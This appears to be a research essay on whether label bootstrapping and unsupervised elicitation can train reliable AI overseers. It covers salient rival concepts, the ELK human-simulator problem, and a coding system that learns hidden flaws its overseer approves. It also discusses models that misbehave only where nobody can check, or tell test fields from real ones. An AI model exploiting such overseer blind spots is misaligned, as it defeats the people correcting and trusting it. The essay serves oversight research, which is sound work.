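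Wen and colleagues argue that their algorithm, ICM, addresses the problem by also requiring labels to predict one another. It did much better than CCS on the same question sets, with 90.9% against 63.0% on common misconceptions. However, mutual predictability can also be higher for a rival concept. Suppose 100 prompts state Alice's opinion, and the model can predict each label with 99% probability if the labels follow her opinion but 90% if they follow the review's sentiment. The scores are 100 × ln 0.99 = −1.0 for her opinion and 100 × ln 0.9 = −10.5 for the sentiment, so the search would select the labels that follow her opinion. A prompt that clearly asks about the review might reverse this, so it is important to test how well prompts work against salient rivals.

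### The preference for poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They had a language model write pairs of poems, kept only the pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the word "sun", and labelled that poem the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance.

The result mostly shows that someone has to communicate a preference. Nothing in the prompt, the poems or the pretrained model indicated that this person liked the sun, so the information argument implies that no method could reliably do better. A human critic with the same instructions would also have scored about 50%. Proponents never claimed otherwise, since they expect a model to find concepts that are named in the prompt and covered in pretraining.

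The word "sun" distinguished the two poems in every pair, much as "Banana" and "Shed" divided the film reviews, but ICM didn't treat this consistent difference as a measure of quality. This is weak evidence about what ICM responds to, and it is mildly encouraging for proponents, although the two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. A more useful experiment would add labelled pairs one at a time and count how many are needed before the model favours poems containing "sun" over poems it would normally judge better.

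### Salient rivals in mathematics, politics and comments

Canavan and colleagues ran the most thorough tests so far, in February 2026. They gave each method some combination of

- a hard set of unlabelled cases from the task of interest,
- an easy set of labelled cases, which were statements about which of two numbers is larger,
- a pretrained language model without any further training.

The methods included CCS, PCA, a probe trained only on the easy set, and bootstrapped few-shot prompting. The last is the closest to label bootstrapping because it reuses the model's verdicts as examples. None of the methods used information about which rival concepts the hard set contained. The model had to answer without reasoning step by step.

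The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each of many grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The researchers then gave one solution in each pair, chosen at random, an additional feature:

| Feature | What they changed | Accuracy lost by most methods |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The prompt reported that a professor gave this solution's answer | More than 10 points |
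| Punctuation | The solution had extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | At most 5 points |
| Tense | The solution was in the past or future tense | At most 2 points |

The sceptics' account fits this pattern if a professor's opinion is more salient to models than punctuation, and punctuation more salient than tense. A more charitable explanation for the largest loss is that the model may have been judging correctness all along, using misleading evidence. A professor's answer is normally good evidence about a mathematics problem, and an 8-billion-parameter model that has to answer at once may be right to give it weight. The professor was right only half the time in this dataset, but the model could detect that only by solving the problems itself.

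That explanation doesn't work for LIAR, the dataset of public statements. Even when the prompt asked about factual correctness, verdicts tended to follow political leaning for every method except ensembles of PCA probes. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method followed it. Asking both questions about the same statements is a useful control because it shows that changing the prompt was not enough to make most methods follow factual correctness instead.

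But the two concepts also differ in difficulty. A model can often classify a statement's politics from its wording, while judging whether the statement is true requires facts about budgets, votes and wages. If the model hadn't learned those facts, no method could have elicited them. Part of the failure may therefore come from a lack of ability rather than from amplifying the wrong concept.

The third dataset, comments on news sites, is less open to this objection because recognising sexually explicit language requires little specialised knowledge. When prompted to identify sexually explicit comments, most methods gave verdicts that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the labels for sexual explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the method closest to label bootstrapping. It followed the prompt even though toxicity otherwise seemed more salient.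 That method failed on LIAR, so this result doesn't establish a general advantage, but it is evidence against the claim that self-labelling always amplifies the most salient concept.

### Rare cases and questions without an answer

Another difficulty for a loop that has to find rare failures is that most of its unlabelled cases belong to one class. Canavan and colleagues tested this on sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They measured AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

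When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only one result was above 0.75. A probe trained only on statements about which number was larger scored 0.87 at recognising malicious commands with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter model. The 0.87 is the study's best result for proponents, and it is what one would expect if the larger model uses similar features to represent truth in both settings.

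In a blog post about the work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the unsupervised methods already did poorly on balanced data because they picked up salient features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths overall, so sorting them by length would have done almost nothing to identify the malicious ones.

Imbalance did less damage on the mathematics problems, and its effect depended on the direction of the imbalance. CCS and PCA did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. This is puzzling because the normalisation in step 3 should harm performance in both cases. If all the solutions are wrong, every text ending in "True" makes a false claim and every text ending in "False" makes a true one, so subtracting the two averages should remove truth along with the final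 word. Canavan and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

They also checked whether methods become less confident when a question has no correct answer. They mixed mathematics solutions with political value judgements, such as how the law should treat gun ownership, and measured how much of the total variation in truth scores came from mathematics:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

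G stands for the mathematics scores, P for the politics scores, and μ for the average of each. Suppose the averages are equal, the mathematics scores have a variance of 4 because the method is confident about them, and the politics scores have a variance of 1. The relative confidence is then 2/2.5 = 80%. It would be 50% if the method were equally confident about both.

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. Some had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which the last term of the formula penalises. Canavan and colleagues explain in the post that bootstrapped few-shot prompting instead ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. With no correct answers to find, the loop turned what was presumably a leaning in the model into a consistent rule, as sceptics predict.

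### What ensembles and easy labels recovered

If the most salient concept is wrong, the intended one may still be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues therefore combined 128 or 256 probes, using either random directions or the principal components of the activations. In one version, they added each probe to a running vote, reversing its predictions if most of them differed from the vote. In the other, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the number comparisons. A separate method trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard set and on the correct labels for the easy set.

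These methods sometimes helped. On LIAR, ensembles of PCA probes followed factual correctness, while all the other methods followed political leaning. The same ensembles still followed toxicity in the comments, and no combination worked reliably across the datasets.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the original CCS normalisation removes the most salient difference between the two texts, the final word, but that the next most salient difference need not be knowledge. The paper instead groups similar cases and normalises each group separately, but this gave no appreciable improvement in the test with the professor.

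The number comparisons were also poor evidence against these rival concepts. They contain no professors, political parties or insults, so their labels couldn't show that the designers wanted correctness rather than agreement with a professor. Adding other simple true and false statements made little difference in preliminary tests, but easy examples that more closely resemble the hard ones might work better. For the patch overseer, short patches would resemble long ones much more than number comparisons resemble mathematics solutions.

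Canavan and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. Their bootstrapping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the results cover relabelling but not retraining. Fine-tuning could strengthen a salient rival, as the majority-vote calculations suggest, but it could also make better use of seed labels than a prompt or a linear probe. The experiments show that salient rivals are a serious problem for current elicitation methods, but not how they would affect the full procedure.

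### Whether salience can be measured in advance

The sceptics' claim that self-training finds the most salient concept depends on how "salient" is defined. If a concept counts as salient because self-training found it, the claim is true whatever the results. If the methods had followed factual correctness on LIAR, a sceptic could have said that correctness was more salient after all. Proponents can make the same mistake by calling a concept salient when elicitation succeeds and not salient when it fails.

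To test the claim, researchers have to measure salience without looking at the verdicts they want to predict. They can do this in at least three ways.

One way to estimate which concept will be amplified is to fit a linear probe for each concept to the model's activations before training, then compare the probes' accuracy or the number of labels each needs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which two features of an image predicted the label equally well. The trained models usually favoured the feature that a linear probe could read more easily before training. Some models relied on a less accurate feature because its relationship to the label was linear.

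To measure a concept's **description length**, researchers give a model the concept's labels in small blocks. Before each block, they train the model on the earlier ones, then count the bits needed to encode the new labels using its predictions. The total is small if the model learns the concept from a few examples. *What they do when in doubt* (2020) recommends this measure because it directly compares two candidate rules and accounts for how fast a model learns each one.

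**Variance explained** is how much of the variation in the activations lies along the direction that separates a concept's two classes. Burns and colleagues used a version of this measure in 2022 and found that the direction of greatest variation separated true from false answers with an average accuracy of 70.1%, almost as well as CCS did. They also found that CCS sometimes worked with a single pair of texts. Both results led them to call truth a salient feature.

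These measures can give different results. A concept could account for a lot of variation but be hard for a linear probe to read, and *Sometimes less is more* (2026) notes that researchers don't even agree on what makes a feature "simple". Some count the linear pieces in the boundary between the classes, and others measure the size of the smallest model that can learn it. A sceptic should therefore choose the measure before running the test.

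The measure of salience also has to differ from the method under test. PCA classifies cases along the direction of greatest variation, so it always follows the concept with the most variance in its data, and this is not evidence about salience. Variance can be tested as a predictor of which concept CCS finds, but it is only partly successful. In a topic-classification task with the words "Banana" and "Shed" added, Farquhar and colleagues found that the correct answer accounted for more of the variation than the added word. PCA therefore did well, but CCS still found the added word from some of its starting points.

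The main studies differ in how they established which concept was salient:

| Study | Basis for calling a concept salient | Before seeing which concept won? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, CCS | Variance and number of unlabelled pairs needed | No, as part of analysing the successful results |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Added the rival and varied how often the prompt repeated it | Yes, but without a numerical measure |
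| Wen and colleagues | Argued that liking the sun is unrelated to a poem's quality | Yes, but without a measurement |
| Canavan and colleagues | Inferred it from which features reduced accuracy or won | No |
| Hermann and Lampinen | Linear probes on untrained models | Yes |

The repetition experiment is a good test of the claim because repeating Alice's opinion should make it more prominent on any reasonable definition. If repetition had made no difference, the claim would have failed. In the instruction-tuned model, more repetitions made the probes more likely to follow her opinion.

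*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) provides measurements closer to label bootstrapping. In a series of small tasks, it compared the feature a model was supposed to use with a misleading alternative by description length, which is shorter for features that are easier to extract. In one sentiment task, the description length was 171 for the misleading feature and 907 for the intended one, while in another it was 897 for the misleading feature and 159 for the intended one. Training generally favoured features that were easier to extract. This supports the sceptics with an independent measure, though the models were small and the rewards did not come from the model's own labels.

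None of the unsupervised elicitation studies above measured both concepts beforehand and used the result to predict which one would be amplified, so the non-circular evidence comes mostly from ordinary supervised training and reinforcement learning. Canavan and colleagues could have made such a prediction on LIAR, because every statement had a label for each concept.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a way to make that prediction. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, and shows that maximising it amounts to finding the shortest description under the pretrained model. Before running a loop like ICM, a researcher could compute this score for the factual labels and for the political ones. If the political labels scored higher, the loop should select them.

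This prediction is nearly guaranteed for an algorithm that directly maximises coherence. Sceptics would then be right that the loop favours whichever concept the model scores highest, and the open question would be how often that is the intended one. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. Proponents expect this condition to hold for concepts such as truth, while sceptics doubt that it holds once a strong rival is present.

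### How seed labels exclude a rival

So far most of the tests have used no labels from the task itself. With seeds, the intended concept can win even if it is less salient. Suppose that, given the overseer's representation, it takes 300 bits to specify "has a flaw" and only 100 to specify "lacks a length check". The simpler concept gives the wrong label on 5% of the seeds. Correcting those exceptions costs about 0.29 bits per seed on average, so the totals are

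| Seeds | "Has a flaw" | "Lacks a length check" |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 300 bits | 157 bits |
| 700 | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| 1,000 | 300 bits | 386 bits |

A learner that chooses the shortest total description follows the shortcut when given 200 seed labels and the intended concept when given 1,000. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) proposes that neural networks behave roughly this way. It reports that description length accurately predicted which features the networks relied on and how this reliance changed with the amount of training data.

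Choosing the right seeds can be more effective than adding more of them. If the designers select patches so that the shortcut is wrong on half of them, correcting its errors takes 1 bit per seed, and the intended concept matches the shortcut after 200 seeds instead of 700. The rivals on LIAR and in the professor experiment should be especially easy to exclude this way, because they are uncorrelated with the truth. Ten correct labels from the task itself would contradict such a rival about five times. If each label is 95% reliable, five contradictions multiply the odds for the intended concept by 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. The model would still need to be able to apply the intended concept, which it may not have been able to do for some of the political statements.

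Pretraining can also shift the preference. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model, on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial one, such as a rule about particular words. Models with more pretraining were more likely to follow the grammatical rule, but this took a great deal of pretraining data. The result supports the proponents' hope that better models will favour deeper concepts. Because the preference can develop late, a larger model may still succeed where a smaller one fails.

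A rival concept may remain in the model's representation even after the overseer's verdicts stop depending on it. According to *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), training on examples that break a misleading pattern can reduce a model's reliance on the pattern while leaving it just as easy for a probe to read. The overseer might therefore rely on the rival concept again in later rounds if thousands of pseudo-labels outweigh a few hundred seeds. Keeping the seeds in every round, with enough weight, should make this less likely.

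Adding more seeds doesn't help when a simpler rival concept agrees with all of them. Suppose "has a flaw" takes 300 bits to specify, while "looks flawed to a reviewer" takes 100 and also fits every seed. Neither concept needs extra bits to correct exceptions, so the totals stay at 300 and 100 whether there are 200 seeds or 200,000. Only changing the representation or the choice of seeds can alter the outcome.

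Designers choose seeds in a way that makes this kind of agreement likely. They leave out patches that reviewers would misjudge, because those labels would be unreliable, but only those patches could separate the two concepts. The more carefully they select for reliability, the more evidence against the rival concept they remove, unless they can establish some labels without relying on a reviewer's impression.

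## What follows for models that judge cases beyond human ability

Developers can check whether an overseer that judges short patches has learned the wrong concept, because somebody can label a disputed patch correctly. As patches get longer, fewer people can do this, and eventually nobody can. The seed labels then all come from cases that careful people judge correctly, so they fit "what is true" and "what a careful person would conclude" equally well.

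### Translating what the model knows or simulating a person

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this problem. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for the owners to follow. Part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a plan and predicts what the security camera will show. The AI then carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best. A plan that tampers with the camera can produce a perfect video while a thief steals the diamond.

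The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't predict the video. The owners therefore add a reporter, a second output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answer. At least two reporters would get every training question right:

- The **direct translator** finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that into an answer.
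- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video, works out what a person watching it would believe, and answers accordingly.

The simulator and the translator disagree only when a plan fools people. If the AI uses the simulator to choose plans, it will favour tampering that nobody can detect. The simulator also scores better than the translator whenever a human labeller makes a mistake, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is marked wrong for giving the correct answer.

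With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which reporter is easier to learn. Christiano and colleagues argue that the translator gets longer as the predictor's way of representing the world moves away from ours, while the simulator's model of a person has a fixed size. The translator can therefore be harder to learn, even though it only has to locate a few concepts in the predictor and the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. For example, the simulator might take 10,000 bits to specify, and the translator 2,000 bits for a predictor that represents the world as solid objects, plus 3,000 for each finer level of description. The translator would then be shorter than the simulator if the predictor used molecules (5,000 bits) or atoms (8,000), but longer if it used fields (11,000).

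"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents an argument from computing time as more promising. The predictor has already worked out where the diamond is, so a reporter that translates the predictor's knowledge can look up the answer, while one that simulates a person has to work out what that person would infer from the video. Penalising slow reporters might therefore select the translator. It won't if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation, and nobody has shown how to build a set of questions that is hard enough in the right way.

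Another idea is to penalise reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's computation, where the finished video appears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a theft occurs. But a robber might disable the camera first and steal the diamond later, if at all. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, though it is still uncertain whether it is. A reporter can therefore answer sooner than the translator if it stops as soon as the predictor has computed either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

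A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend on the details of the predictor's internal state, since a reporter that simulates a human needs only the video. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample of a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers depend on the internal state, as the proposal requires, but they don't translate what that state represents.

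Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe one plausible situation where it fails, because they want methods that work however capable models become. Their counterexamples therefore show that training could produce the simulator, but they don't estimate how often it would. They call it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly. But label bootstrapping doesn't make training more likely to produce the translator. A simulator labels hard scenes with the answers people would give, so retraining it on those labels can only make it better at predicting people's answers.

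### Harder material and missing distinctions

A case can be beyond human ability because there is too much material. For example, nobody can follow data through forty files, although a competent reviewer could follow any single step. It can also be beyond human ability because the right verdict depends on a distinction that people don't know about and that no seed label reflects.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate both with an example in which, to get better labels, a person operates the vault and tries to fool other people. A person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits one of them, while an observer checks three others and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and can label the scene correctly, which penalises a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses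 still matches the operator's labels. It answers wrongly only when the AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

For harder material, simulating a person is harmless if that person has unlimited time and patience. The developers want an overseer that judges forty-file patches as a tireless reviewer would, but they worry that it will simulate an ordinary reviewer with an hour to spare. Even the tireless reviewer is wrong when a needed distinction is missing.

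The positions in the dispute lead to different expectations for the two situations:

| Position | Harder material | Missing distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling adds no evidence about the intended concept | Verdicts can improve, but the seeds may not settle whose standard they follow | Nothing shows which side of the distinction the designers would call flawed |
| Self-training strengthens existing leanings | Gains where right verdicts already lead, growing errors elsewhere | The model becomes surer of the ordinary human verdict |
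| The concept only needs selecting | Success if the model can already apply the concept at this length | Success if pretraining produced the distinction and tied it to the concept |
| Unlabelled cases carry information | Success through patches of intermediate length | The loop may find a new group of cases but can't tell what to call it |
| Computation makes verdicts reachable | Success, as with long sums | Success if the distinction follows from what the model already has |

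The evidence favours proponents of bootstrapping on harder material. The addition model and the rotated-digit classifier both went well beyond their labelled cases. But both times the designers supplied a sequence of small steps, and there was no strong alternative to ordinary addition or ordinary digits for the models to learn.

There is much less evidence on missing distinctions. The proponents' best argument concerns cases like the transistor attack, which people fail to notice even though their concept of tampering already covers it. Anyone who learned how the attack worked would agree that it was tampering, and a model that understands both transistors and the word "tampering" might recognize this unaided. The argument is weaker when people who understood the distinction would still disagree about its importance, for example over whether a safe patch that makes a system harder to audit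 counts as flawed.

### Whether anyone would notice a failure

Developers who deploy an overseer on cases that nobody can judge have no golden labels to score its verdicts against. An overseer that fails by becoming a human simulator might also attract little suspicion, because it gives exactly the verdicts its users find convincing.

Jan Leike, who worked on the weak-to-strong experiments, calls relying on verdicts that humans can't check a "leap of faith on generalization" in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He also expects superhuman models to recognise the cases that nobody can check, which makes those cases a natural place for a hostile model to start misbehaving. If it misbehaved only there, tests on other cases would not detect it.

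Leike would rather avoid the leap and suggests using weak-to-strong training as one check among many. Developers could compare a model's claims with those of a copy trained on human labels, with its own critiques, and with its answers when the question is reworded. A model that passes every check is either truthful or lying extremely consistently, and each added check increases the ability needed to lie that consistently.

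Checking for consistency works less well against a human simulator, because a careful person's beliefs are also fairly consistent. Comparing pairs of cases might expose the simulator. If tampering is obvious in one scene and hidden in an almost identical one, a simulator will report it only in the first. Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter could also learn to look consistent across scenes, though this would make its task harder.

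Proponents can also test by analogy. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh recommends testing oversight methods in fields where people know the answers, using the same model that developers intend to deploy. These fields need not be easier. For example, designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as AI safety research, but people have worked on it for longer and can judge the results better. Ansh expects skills to transfer more easily from one hard field to another than from easy cases to hard ones.

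Ansh grants that a scheming model could probably tell the test field from the real one and behave well only in the test. But even with honest models, if cryptographers supply the golden labels, an overseer that reports what is true and one that reports what an expert cryptographer would conclude will both score perfectly. The test can therefore rule out an overseer that imitates its less expert labellers, but not one that imitates experts. Questions whose answers don't depend on anyone's judgement, such as the bloggers' stated gender in the ICM experiments, make better tests.

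Rare, expensive checks avoid the problem of analogy because they examine the actual cases, but there are too few of them to find rare flaws reliably. If one verdict in a thousand hides a serious flaw, checking 300 verdicts at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one such flaw. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 checks, or 58 years of work for a security team that needs a week for each. The team would also be unable to judge some of the cases.

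### Training another system against the overseer

An overseer with a low error rate can still be dangerous if another system trains on its approval. Suppose an AI coding system starts out writing 30 sound patches for every patch with a hidden flaw. The overseer approves 90% of the sound patches and all of the flawed ones, which look tidier because they skip the difficult part of the task. Under the formula for majority rewards, with approval as the reward and β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of a hidden flaw by exp(0.1), or about 1.1.

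| | Start | After 34 rounds | After 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden flaws per sound patch | 1 to 30 | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Patches the overseer approves | 90% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 87% | 45% | 1% |

The developers see only the middle row, which improves throughout. The overseer hasn't changed, but training has moved the coding system towards the patches that the overseer gets wrong. Something similar but mild happened to the Countdown models in He and colleagues' work, which learned to produce wrong answers that their own check accepted.

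Leike wanted to use weak-to-strong training mainly to build reward models, and acknowledged that his team had not yet studied how well such models hold up when other systems are optimised against them. Label bootstrapping could make them less robust. If the developers retrain the overseer on its own pseudo-labels for the coding system's latest patches, those labels will mark most of the patches with hidden flaws as sound, and the next overseer will approve such patches with more confidence.

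### Buying labels where the overseer is likely to be wrong

Developers who can check only a few verdicts may miss errors if they choose the ones where the overseer is least confident. A model's confidence is about the concept it applies, which may not be whether the verdict is correct. For example, an overseer that simulates reviewers can be nearly certain that a reviewer would approve a faulty patch, and so be confident in a wrong verdict.

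Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested better ways to choose. They trained models on about 17,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. For each problem the model samples a group of answers, and an answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm converts each reward r into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training promotes or discourages that answer:

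advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The researchers could buy correct labels for 20% of the problems, with majority votes available as labels for the others. Their measure of a label's value is the distance between two lists of advantages, one computed from the correct label and one from the majority vote. Here is the distance for a group of eight answers:

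| Sampled answers | Value of the correct label |
|---|---|
| The majority is right | 0 |
| Five share a wrong answer, three are right | 5.7 |
| Five share a wrong answer, one is right | 4.9 |
| Five share a wrong answer, none is right | 2.8 |

A correct label is worth most when the model often finds the right answer but prefers another. Calculating the value requires the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues built a method, CARE, that estimates it beforehand:

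1. One small classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right, using the model's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the votes divide.
2. The method keeps the majority label for the problems with the highest estimates, giving less weight to the less certain ones.
3. For the other problems, a second classifier estimates how many minority answers are right, and from this the value of a correct label.
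4. The method buys labels for the most valuable problems and discards the rest.
5. Both classifiers learn from the labels bought so far.

They compared this with other ways of spending the same budget, in which every problem without a bought label kept its majority label. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

| Correct labels | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
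|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, where the votes are most divided | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, by the model's average probability for its responses | 22.2% | 32.7% | 36.2% |
| 20%, by true value | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Using either measure of confidence to choose which problems to buy labels for worked about as well as choosing at random, which in turn worked about as well as buying no labels. Wrong majority labels on the remaining problems made most of these runs collapse, which could have hidden any benefit of choosing by confidence. The runs did better when they used only the bought labels.

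Although CARE could only estimate value, it even beat selection by true value, probably because it also discarded unreliable pseudo-labels. So part of its gain came from new information and part from no longer training on mistakes. Replacing the second classifier with random label purchases lowered accuracy, which suggests that the choice of labels mattered too.

CARE can't be applied to the patch overseer unchanged. Suppose the overseer marks a flawed patch "sound" in all eight samples. Every sample earns 1 with the majority label and 0 with the correct label. Either way, every reward equals the average, so the advantages and the label's estimated value are all zero. The method would therefore ignore the patches on which the overseer is unanimously wrong, where a rival concept does the most damage. Developers would have to train directly on labels for these patches, as they do with seeds.

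These models would also need labels that separate the rival concepts. A commenter on Ansh's post suggests that a model with several hypotheses about what its supervisor wants should devise cases where the hypotheses disagree and the supervisor can still answer reliably. Ordinary reviewers can't supply labels that separate "has a flaw" from "looks flawed to a reviewer", but the vault operator's trick can produce them. A programmer who hides a flaw in a long patch knows the correct label, however well the flaw is hidden. A few such labels would heavily favour "has a flaw" by the earlier odds calculation, but they would not separate it from "has a flaw of a kind that programmers know how to plant".

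### New human judgements in every round

Christiano had earlier proposed a different form of bootstrapping, for agents that take whichever action they expect an overseer to approve. A person evaluating an action can first consult the current version of the agent. Their combined judgement trains the next version, which then helps the same person evaluate harder actions. The person needs to rate only some actions, because a model can be trained to predict the other ratings.

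The first overseer learns from labels on short patches. It then examines a 20-file patch and points the reviewer to a suspicious value in one file and the place where another file uses it. The reviewer checks those two places, confirms the flaw and labels the patch. The second overseer learns from labels on 20-file patches and helps with 50-file ones.

Like self-training, this procedure uses each model to produce the labels for the next. But each label also depends on the judgement of a reviewer who has looked at the case and knows which concept is intended, so unlike a pseudo-label, it can add evidence about that concept.

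The advantage disappears if she stops checking the patches herself. If she just accepts the overseer's verdict on nine patches out of ten, nine out of ten of the labels are pseudo-labels recorded under her name. The overseer also selects what to show her. An overseer that simulates reviewers would point out what reviewers usually notice, so she might approve a patch with a flaw that neither she nor the overseer had identified.

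Christiano and colleagues raise a deeper objection in their vault example. AI assistants can help people learn new facts and so recognise attacks they would have missed. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than training one to explain it to people. They compare predicting how a protein folds with explaining why it folds that way. If explanation takes more computation, the vault's AI could use knowledge that the vault's owners can't acquire with the same amount.

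This objection depends on their demand that training an AI with oversight should cost little more than training it without. Developers might avoid the objection by spending more on oversight, or by limiting the systems they oversee to what assisted reviewers can follow. Competition would make both hard to sustain.

Leike expects developers to combine assisted judgement with weak-to-strong training. For instance, people could judge some debates between AI systems, and a strong model would learn to extend those judgements to new debates. His target is a model with up to 10,000 times the pretraining compute of a human-level one, or four factors of ten. He estimates that simple weak-to-strong training could cover one factor, and that one or two more could be covered because judging work is easier than producing it. That leaves one or two for assisted oversight. He acknowledges that these are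 guesses, and compute is an imperfect measure of ability.

Ansh likewise treats assisted and weak-to-strong methods as one research programme, but they differ in how well developers can test them against a hostile model. A reply to the post argues that if one team secretly trained a model to defeat the method being tested, some assisted methods could pass but no weak-to-strong method could. A model that misbehaves only where nobody can check would pass any test that relies on its good behaviour elsewhere.

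### Formal proof and other outside checks

The result of an outside check doesn't depend on what the overseer or its reviewers believe. The strictest example is a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write out every step of a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

The axioms already determine which proofs are valid, but a model often can't tell, so the proof checker Lean gives it new information. In the earlier example, where the right answer starts at 40% probability, a check that rewards only right answers would raise that to 64% after one round and 83% after two. Repeated training also can't make the checker more lenient.

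A recent release of mathematical results shows the value and limits of such a check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on open problems from an unreleased internal model, with Lean versions of some of the proofs (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors.

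The warning soon proved justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after releasing them. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. The error spread from one manuscript to the next much as a wrong pseudo-label spreads between rounds of bootstrapping.

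Accounts differ on who noticed. OpenAI credited an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts. The Infobae article also reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the unchecked proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

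Human checking was slow by comparison. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a proof verified in Lean. OpenAI had noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. The model had produced a Lean proof of every result in a smaller August release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

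This shows what a loop could gain from an outside check, and how quickly a strong model's unchecked work can exceed what people can check. It is not evidence about label bootstrapping itself, because OpenAI has not described the model's training that way.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people also have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended one. If a definition of "prime number" included 1, Lean could accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

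A developer can likewise write a specification for a patch, for example that no user can read another user's files, and ask for a proof that the patch meets it. Such a proof can establish that the patch is "sound" in that respect, which running test inputs cannot. The question of which concept the designers meant remains, but it now concerns a specification that people can read instead of a patch of hundreds of files. The proof covers only what the designers thought to specify. It also depends on assumptions that an attack through an unknown property of transistors could violate, even if every step of the proof is correct.

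### Judgements that no outside check reaches

Each of these sources of information has limits. Bought labels can cover only what someone is able to establish, whatever the price, and assisted judgement can cover only what a person can follow with help. Formal proof can go well beyond both, because Lean can check a proof that nobody understands, but it works only for questions that people can state exactly. All three may be unable to settle whether a plan for aligning a more powerful model is wise, or whether people would welcome a patch if they understood all its consequences.

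Even when people can't check a whole judgement, checking parts of it can make it more reliable. Suppose the verdict on a plan depends on ten claims, all of which must hold, and the overseer is right about each 90% of the time, independently of the others. With no checks, it is right about all ten only 35% of the time. If people or proofs can settle eight of the claims, the overseer has to judge only the other two, and it is right about both 81% of the time.

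The remaining two claims, however, are probably the ones where a missing distinction matters or where the overseer and its reviewers share an error, so they won't be a random selection. The checks on the other eight are also weak evidence about these two if the overseer treats the two kinds of claim differently. A human simulator would do so without any intention to deceive. It would agree with the evidence on the eight claims, because people can see that evidence, and report what people would believe on the other two.

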